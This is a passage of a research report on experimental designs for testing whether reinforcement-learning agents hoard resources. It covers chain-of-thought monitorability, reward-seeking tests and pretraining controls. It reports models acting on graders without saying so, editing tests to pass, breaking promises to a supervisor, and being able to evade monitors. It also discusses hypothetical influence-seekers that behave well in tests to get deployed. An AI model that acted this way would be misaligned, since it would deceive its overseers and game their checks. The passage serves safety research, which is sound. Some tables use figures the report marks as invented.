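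The absence of such a sentence is weaker evidence. The same paper examined two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model on tests designed to bring out reasoning about graders, the automated processes that score a model. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they acted on the grader without mentioning it. Even when written reasoning mentions a motive, the final action may not match it.

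Language models' reasoning may be getting harder to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well Astra's chain of thought can be monitored. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows an ability to evade monitors rather than a tendency to do so. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and judged Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

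If a model can leave a motive out of its chain of thought, researchers studying hoarding cannot rule out that motive just because the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts also objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing each piece of text. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. The Sokoban network is limited evidence that such loops can be read. It runs its three layers three times before each move, and researchers watched its plans improve from pass to pass. But they already knew what a Sokoban plan should look like, and nobody has a comparable list of what a frontier model's reasoning might contain.

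Researchers can also ask a model why it bought the machine, but its answers may not match how it plays, as in Borah's commons experiment. Similarly, models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking* could state newly learned facts when asked but often failed to bring them up during a task.

### Probes can find information that a model does not use

Probes don't rely on a model's own account, but they can mislead in other ways. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three small language models (0.5 to 1.5 billion weights) on tic-tac-toe. Before training, the models chose the best move at most 8% of the time, even when the researchers forced them to use the required answer format. After training, they chose it 27% to 76% of the time.

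The researchers then compared probes before and after training, scoring each by AUC. For a yes-or-no question, AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1 both times. A probe for the strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, stayed at about 0.86.

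Training made the models much better players but did not change what the probes could detect. A researcher who probed a language model for the surplus S might likewise find it equally readable before and after training, even if training had made the model hoard.

Nagar and Tan also gave the models boards that could never occur in a legal game. Probes distinguished these from legal boards perfectly at every layer, but the models still answered with ordinary moves. In the coin economy, the prompt states how many coins the agent has, so a probe will almost certainly find that number in the activations, but this would not show that the model cares about coins.

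Editing the model's activations gives stronger evidence. The researchers took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from the first board to the second at the point where the model gives its answer. Copying at layer 25 of 28 switched the answer to the first board's best move in 66 pairs. The model gave that move in 10 pairs without copying, and in 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

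Training changed the network most visibly around layer 12, where the stage of the game became far more prominent in how the network arranged its representations of the boards. This change was a poor guide to where the network decided its move. However, the copying test covered only the position of the answer, so the middle layers could still have influenced the move through other parts of the text.

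Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to rely more on facts already explicit in the prompt, and did not develop higher-level strategic concepts. This conclusion is less certain than the probe results, because they read the activations only at the end of the prompt and would have missed anything the models computed while generating their reasoning. They also tested only a few concepts, most of them chosen in advance.

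Sparse autoencoders can search more widely. These networks break activations down into many features, each active on only a few inputs. But *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily. Feature 500 before reinforcement learning may be unrelated to feature 500 afterwards, so a researcher cannot just compare the two lists to see what the reward changed. The paper proposes tracking changes with a fixed autoencoder instead.

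### Hoarding for the grader's approval

A language model may also hoard because it predicts that its grader rewards hoarding. *Measuring Reward-Seeking* defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model trained on text about business simulations might predict that they reward growth, and buy the second machine for that reason. This explanation hardly applies to a from-scratch agent in the coin economy, because none of the four numbers it receives describes a grader.

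If a model hoards for approval, it should stop when told that the grader disapproves. The obvious test is to say so in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In an example from the paper, GPT-5.5 received conflicting preferences from a grader and a user, treated the conflict as a test, and wrote its code in the user's style.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed by training them on invented documents. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 articles, memos and other texts describing a world in which it was true. The texts might describe, for example, a grader that prefers double quotation marks in Python code. None of the texts showed an AI following the preference, because the model might then have copied that behaviour.

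An early version of this method failed because, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership supported the law, and adopted the style.

The final method uses two copies of the model and sets two parties against each other. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style f and another party, such as the users, prefers the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers then measure

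$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where R is how often the model uses style f, G is the grader, D is the other party and ¬f is the alternative style. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The researchers mostly compare log odds instead of rates, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% cannot move much further.

### Does the belief test work?

The researchers first tried the method on the three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, that they had trained as model organisms to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each organism was trained to please every time. The organism trained to please the grader, for instance, showed an 81-point gap in favour of the grader over users.

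On the three other sets of tasks, however, the organism trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that organism and the original model's existing preference for the grader. They may be right, but the organisms were meant to check the method, and the check is less convincing when a wrong reading is explained only afterwards.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew on average as reinforcement learning continued. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

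In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking at the early checkpoint, probably because they made honesty in general more prominent in the model's reasoning, so the comparison between the two copies matters more than either rate alone.

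The researchers also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

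These results make reward-seeking a serious rival explanation for hoarding in a language model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, because the training that produces the hoarding may also make the model more attentive to its grader. The evidence that this attention increases during ordinary training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

### The belief test in the coin economy

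A researcher could apply the method to hoarding by writing documents in which a grader of business simulations and an owner disagree about surplus machines. The table gives invented rates of buying the second machine in the test position.

| What drives the model | Documents: grader wants surplus, owner does not | Documents: owner wants surplus, grader does not |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | 85% | 15% |
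| The owner's wishes | 15% | 85% |
| Neither | 70% | 70% |

The last row would fit either a model that values machines or one that never recalled the documents while playing. The researchers warn that implanted beliefs often don't show up in complex tasks, and that they had to adjust their documents and training a lot to get reliable results. Testing a model organism trained to please the grader in the same economy would show whether the test can work there.

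A result like the one in the first row would not show that the model isn't acquisitive either. The method cannot distinguish a model that wants approval from one that seeks it because it expects a disapproving grader to modify it before it can gather resources elsewhere. Another pair of documents could help, one describing a grader whose scores decide how developers retrain the model and the other a grader whose scores nobody uses. If only the first grader's disapproval stops the hoarding, the model probably cares about what follows from the score.

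### Other things a model might seek

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several goals that training could plausibly produce. A fitness-seeker, in this account, is an AI that pursues being selected by training, or something closely tied to it. The essay describes three idealised kinds:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward.
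- A return-on-the-action seeker wants whatever strengthens the single action it is taking, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it.
- An influence-seeker wants to keep shaping how the AI behaves once it is in use, and will give up reward to do so.

The first two behave identically when a game gives a single undiscounted reward at the end. In the coin economy with the order reward, neither has a reason to buy the second machine if it understands the rules. But if the model regards months of work as one episode, extra money or access could raise its eventual reward, and reward-seeking would become a cause of acquisitive behaviour.

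Redwood Research expects developers to notice reward-on-the-episode seekers fairly early. One way to do so is an "honest test", in which developers give an AI full control of its own weights and training inside a sealed environment and truthfully tell it so. An AI that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if developers then decide not to deploy it. But the AI may not believe the offer, and training it on such tests could teach it to distrust them.

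Influence-seekers are harder to catch, because they would behave well in an honest test so that they get deployed. The essay warns that training away visible reward-seeking could leave developers with an AI of this kind. No experiment backs this argument, but it bears on how to use the belief test. If researchers repeatedly retrained a hoarding model until the test found no sensitivity to the grader, they could end up with a model that hoards only when it expects no consequences.

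## Can one experiment combine clear attribution with resemblance to deployed agents?

One experiment can largely combine the two. With an ordinary language model and a good control arm, researchers can measure how much of the model's needless buying comes from the reward. Measuring how much comes from pretraining is harder because it requires several models pretrained on different text. A few research groups have built such models.

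### Removing talk of AI from pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* is the most controlled study found for this report. The researchers pretrained four language models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced every document that a keyword filter linked to AI, about 9% of the total. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

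The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. The misaligned option was tempting because it served aims such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose it. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the scenarios, and the middle column gives results for the rest.

| What the model read about AI | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios | Covered scenarios, after further training |
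|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary text and badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Ordinary text and well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |

In further training, the models first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of answers to prefer the better one. This shrank the gap between the ordinary and filtered models from 14 points to 4. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI then chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model did. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The timing of the documents also mattered, because when they were added only in a final billion tokens of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned option 74% of the time before further training and 46% after it.

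The study did not use reinforcement learning, and the researchers had the resources for only one pretraining run per condition. OpenAI tried similar documents on a model resembling its o4-mini and found that the effects of the misaligned documents tended to disappear after reasoning training. Researchers comparing such models on hoarding should therefore check that the models still differ after reinforcement learning.

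### Commerce stays in

The filter removed documents that mentioned large language models, AI companies or fictional machines such as HAL 9000. It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "manipulates". Some of the removed text had little to do with AI, including a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on professional networking. But the filter did not screen for money, trade or investment.

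A filtered model could therefore still have learned to hoard from business writing. If it bought fewer surplus machines than the ordinary model after the same reinforcement learning, imitation of fictional AI would be a likely cause of the difference. If it bought just as many, business strategy or the reward could still explain the purchases.

The filter also leaves in text about human villains. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and all four became misaligned on unrelated questions. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the filtered model produced an argument that men should hold most decision-making power. Narrow fine-tuning can evidently cause broader misalignment even in a model trained on very little text about AI.

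Filtering out commerce would be much harder, because buying and selling appear in novels, news, history and law. A thorough filter might leave a model that couldn't understand the coin economy.

Another option is a model trained only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Its developers digitised the documents without modern text-recognition models, which can insert present-day facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several smaller models with training cutoffs between 1875 and 1913.

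The training data of models trained only on old text cannot mention HAL 9000, but it does include plenty about merchants and factories. Prompting a modern model to respond as if it were 1930 is no substitute, since *Time Machine Experiments* reports that such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge. A researcher would also have to make sure that fine-tuning an old-text model into an agent does not introduce modern ideas.

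### The same network without pretraining

A researcher can measure the total contribution of pretraining by training the same network from random weights on the same text interface. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million weights, in a text version of the grid world BabyAI. The agent read a description of a room and chose among six commands to complete tasks such as fetching an object or unlocking a door.

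The pretrained model succeeded in 80% of its tasks after 250,000 steps, while the network that started from random weights was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. Both figures are averages over four seeds.

The comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining. The random network kept the pretrained layer that turns words into numbers. It also had a new output for each command, whereas the pretrained model scored commands as text. When the researchers made the random network score commands as text too, it failed.

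In the coin economy, this comparison would give both networks the same reward, descriptions and choices, unlike the comparison of a Q-learner with a language model. But the random network would first have to learn to fill orders. That would probably take far more than 1.5 million steps, and each step takes a lot of computation with 780 million weights. The researcher can't shrink the networks very far either, because Carta and colleagues found that a pretrained model with 80 million weights learned much less well than the larger one.

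### Adding documents to a finished model

*Alignment Pretraining* puts the cost of training each of its models at $35,000, for about 20,000 GPU-hours. Training ten ordinary and ten filtered models to separate the filter's effect from chance would cost $700,000.

Adding documents at the end takes much less compute. The final billion tokens made up about 0.2% of the total and took roughly 40 GPU-hours. A researcher could give one copy of a model documents in which businesses always expand, another copy documents in which they stop when they have enough, and a third copy unrelated text. All three would then train on the same reward.

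It is doubtful that this would create the intended prior. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a fictional shipping world in which a model decides which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models read documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, some read about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and control models read unrelated text. All the models then learned from 8,192 examples in which maximising profit and following the charter led to the same choice.

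When the motives later conflicted, the largest charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the corresponding profit model chose profit 92% of the time, so the documents had worked. But when the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In a different model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over the control when the model learned from examples, but by only 8 when it learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. After that reinforcement learning, both versions leaned towards profit. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

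This is the closest existing experiment to one on hoarding. Its most interesting result is that the control model came to prefer profit, even though it was trained on no documents about profit-seeking dispatchers and the reward could not distinguish the two motives. Comparing prices may be easier to learn than following seven rules. Alternatively, the model may have acquired a preference for profit in pretraining, although the world was fictional. If from-scratch agents in the same world also came to prefer profit, pretraining would not be needed to explain the preference.

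Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that documents can change a model's stated opinions without having the intended effect on what it learns from a reward. They gave Llama-3.3-70B about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, then trained it on coding problems with faulty tests that it could exploit. The model spoke well of reward hacking when asked, but after learning to hack, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had not read the documents.

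Documents worked better when they created a new association. Models trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge ethical questions by consequences were more likely to judge them that way after learning to hack. If a model has already learned in pretraining to associate growth with success, documents that praise restraint may have little effect or even backfire.

### Controls for an ordinary language model

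Most researchers will have to start from an ordinary language model. The table lists four controls that make its behaviour easier to interpret.

| Control | What it rules out | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the starting model | Training created all of the habit | The training procedure increased the habit, whatever the reward |
| Add a sham-reward arm | The procedure explains the whole increase | The reward only strengthened a habit from pretraining |
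| Repeat with other model families | The result is a quirk of one model | The families share a habit because they read similar text |
| Use neutral words | The effect depends on business vocabulary | The model recognises an investment without the vocabulary |

The starting model's behaviour should be measured carefully. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suggests that this behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, probably because the model learns from its own answers. The measurement should also use several versions of the prompt. *Alignment Pretraining* averaged over eight, with the options in both orders, because small models often favour whichever option comes first. In the coin economy, a model might buy more often just because the prompt lists "buy" before "wait".

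Random rewards can improve a language model's performance in mathematics, so the experiment needs a sham arm with random rewards. These rewards must vary within each group of games, because a group with equal rewards gives GRPO no learning signal. A researcher can copy the rewards from a group in the order arm and assign them at random to the games in a sham group. If five of the eight games in the order-arm group earned 1, five randomly chosen games in the sham group also earn 1.

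Shuffling the sham arm's own rewards would be worse. Once the order arm fills nearly every order, its updates almost stop. A sham arm that still failed half the time would keep getting large random updates, so the two arms would no longer match.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows how such a control can prevent a mistake. It studied reward models, which score other models' answers. Fine-tuning one of them on harmful preferences reduced the angle between its representations of sound and harmful answers from 28 degrees to 3.5, making the two almost identical. This change could easily have been mistaken for the reason the model now preferred harmful answers. But fine-tuning on a preference for politeness reduced the angle almost as much, from 30 degrees to 4, without producing a preference for harmful answers.

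The weakness of a sham arm is that its agents do not learn to fill orders, so the difference between the arms also includes any effects of becoming competent at the task. Jose and Stastny also trained some models in the same coding environment with the loopholes closed. The equivalent here would be an order arm in which the shop sells only one machine, so that agents could learn the task without ever practising a surplus purchase. If the test then offered a second machine and these agents bought it as often as those in the regular order arm, surplus buying would be a by-product of learning the task.

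Repeating the experiment in another model family means repeating the sham arm too, since random rewards do not affect all models alike.

Renaming needs some care because it can lower a trained model's performance. The success rate of Carta and colleagues' model fell by 13% when they gave the objects in its grid world invented names such as "faze dax", and by 87% when they replaced its commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward". When they put everything in French, the model did worse than chance on a simple navigation task.

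If a researcher renamed "buy" after training, surplus buying might disappear because the agent no longer understood its commands. It would be safer to train separate models on the neutral version from the start and check that they fill orders just as reliably. Even then, a converter that costs 10 tokens and produces 1 per step is recognisable as an investment.

### Subtracting the sham result

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a language model in the test position buys the unneeded second machine in 12% of games before training, 20% after training with the sham reward, and 35% after training with the order reward.

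Buying has risen by 23 points, but training with an uninformative reward produces 8 of them. The reward's content accounts for the other 15:

$$35 - 12 = (20 - 12) + (35 - 20) = 8 + 15$$

Without the sham arm, the researcher would have overstated the reward's effect by about half.

The 15-point estimate also needs a margin of error. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 to 22 points with sixteen runs per arm. With three runs per arm, it is about −8 to 38 points, which includes zero.

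A few runs can be enough to detect a very large effect. Jose and Stastny compared four runs of the model exposed to their documents with five runs of the one that was not, and all four scored higher on misalignment than any of the five. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the probability of this split by chance is 1/126, or about 0.008.

Percentage points can mislead when models start from different rates. In the example, sham training multiplies the odds of buying by about 1.8, and the odds are 2.2 times as high with the order reward as with the sham reward. If a model from another family started at 2% and its odds changed by the same factors, it would reach 3.6% with the sham reward and 7.5% with the order reward. The reward's effect would be about 4 points instead of 15, so researchers who compare families should report odds as well as percentages.

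Renaming adds another comparison. Suppose the three figures with neutral words were 4%, 12% and 27%. The reward would still add 15 points, and the business vocabulary would account only for a habit the model had from the start. If the figures were 4%, 12% and 14%, the reward would add only 2 points, and most of its effect would depend on the vocabulary.

### A staged experiment

A researcher could begin with many from-scratch runs that take little compute to find out which rewards matter, then train language models on some of those rewards. The first stage might compare four rewards in the coin economy, all given at step 60.

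| Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1 for filling the order | The main test |
| Credit for each coin up to 90 | Shows whether partial credit encourages surplus buying |
| 1 for filling the order, minus a small charge for each unneeded machine | Should discourage surplus buying |
| Credit for every coin | Checks that the training and the measurement work |

Each reward could be used in three training economies. In the first, machines never break and the agent always knows the size of its order. In the second, machines can break in half of the games. In the third, the order size is uncertain in half of the games. The agent can always see which kind of game it is in, so it can learn that a reserve is useless in safe games, where machines never break and the order size is known. All agents then take the same test in a safe game. This would show whether an agent that has needed a reserve in some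 games still builds one when it has no use for it.

Four rewards in three economies make 12 conditions. Each condition has a real and a sham arm with 16 seeds per arm, so the first stage takes 384 runs, or about 110 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate. Even if no reward had any effect, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 comparisons would look significant at the 5% level. The researcher should therefore repeat the promising conditions with new seeds before moving on.

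The second stage trains a language model in six of the 12 conditions. One rewards every coin, as a check. Two had the largest effects among the other nine, and three are a random sample of the seven rejected after the first stage. With the same number of seeds, this takes 192 runs and about 640 GPU-hours for each model family.

The test could also measure how strong the habit is. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the charter's choice cost than the cheapest one. The model trained on a few profit examples quickly stopped following the charter as the extra cost rose, while the model trained only on ambiguous examples hardly changed its choices. A researcher could likewise state a growing penalty for the surplus machine and see when each agent stops buying it. From-scratch agents would need an input for the penalty and some experience of it in training.

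### Four possible outcomes

In what follows, an agent counts as acquisitive if the order reward leads it to buy more surplus machines than the matching sham reward.

If both kinds of agent are acquisitive, the effect probably doesn't depend on pretraining, which is a good reason to look for it in other systems with similar rewards. The two kinds may still buy for different reasons, just as sellers in the pricing studies probably had different reasons for charging high prices. For instance, the from-scratch agents may be compensating for their own random purchases late in the game.

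If only the from-scratch agents are acquisitive, the language model may not have had to learn through play that its order was safe. This explanation fits a result from Carta and colleagues, in which adding useless commands such as "sleep" and "think" slowed the other agents' learning but not the pretrained model's. However, the language model may have had too little training, since it plays thousands of games while a from-scratch agent plays millions. If it did not buy more machines when rewarded for every coin either, the lack of extra purchases under the order reward is not informative.

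If instead only the language model is acquisitive, that would suggest that the reward strengthens something from pretraining. The researcher would still need to check that the from-scratch agents had tried buying a second machine often enough during training to learn from it. The researcher could then look for the source by using neutral words, a filtered model and the test of beliefs about the grader. This result would matter a great deal for deployed agents, and a study of from-scratch agents alone would have missed it.

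Finally, it may turn out that neither kind of agent is acquisitive. If the reward for every coin worked in both, then the order reward has little or no effect in this economy, or at least an effect too small to detect reliably with 16 runs per arm. This result would be weak evidence about an agent that can accumulate money, access and computing power over several weeks.

### Does the screening discard too much?

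A critic could object that the first stage discards conditions that matter only for language models. A reward may have an effect only when combined with a habit from pretraining, and a from-scratch agent has no such habits.

This serious problem can arise even between language models. The documents that Baines and colleagues wrote had no effect on a model with 4 billion weights at any of the three doses tested, but changed the behaviour of models with 12 billion weights or more. A researcher who had screened the idea on the small model would have dropped it.

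The critic is clearly right about conditions that involve language. A from-scratch agent whose only input is four numbers cannot respond to a job title, a description of the grader or the word "investment", so researchers should test these conditions directly on language models.

When choosing rewards and game rules for the second stage, an easy precaution is to measure how often the language model buys surplus machines in each of the three economies before fine-tuning. If it already does so often in one of them, that economy belongs in the second stage regardless of how the from-scratch agents behaved, because a reward can easily strengthen a behaviour that is already common.

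The random draw of three of the seven rejected conditions is a further check on the screen. It would probably show whether the screen fails in general, but it can miss individual conditions that were wrongly rejected. If two of the seven matter for language models, the draw will miss both 29% of the time.

In the coin economy, it may be best to skip the screening. Running all 384 runs with a language model would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, only twice as many as the second stage. In a game as large as Freeciv, at about 180 GPU-hours per run, the same number of runs would take about 69,000 GPU-hours, so most groups would need to screen first.
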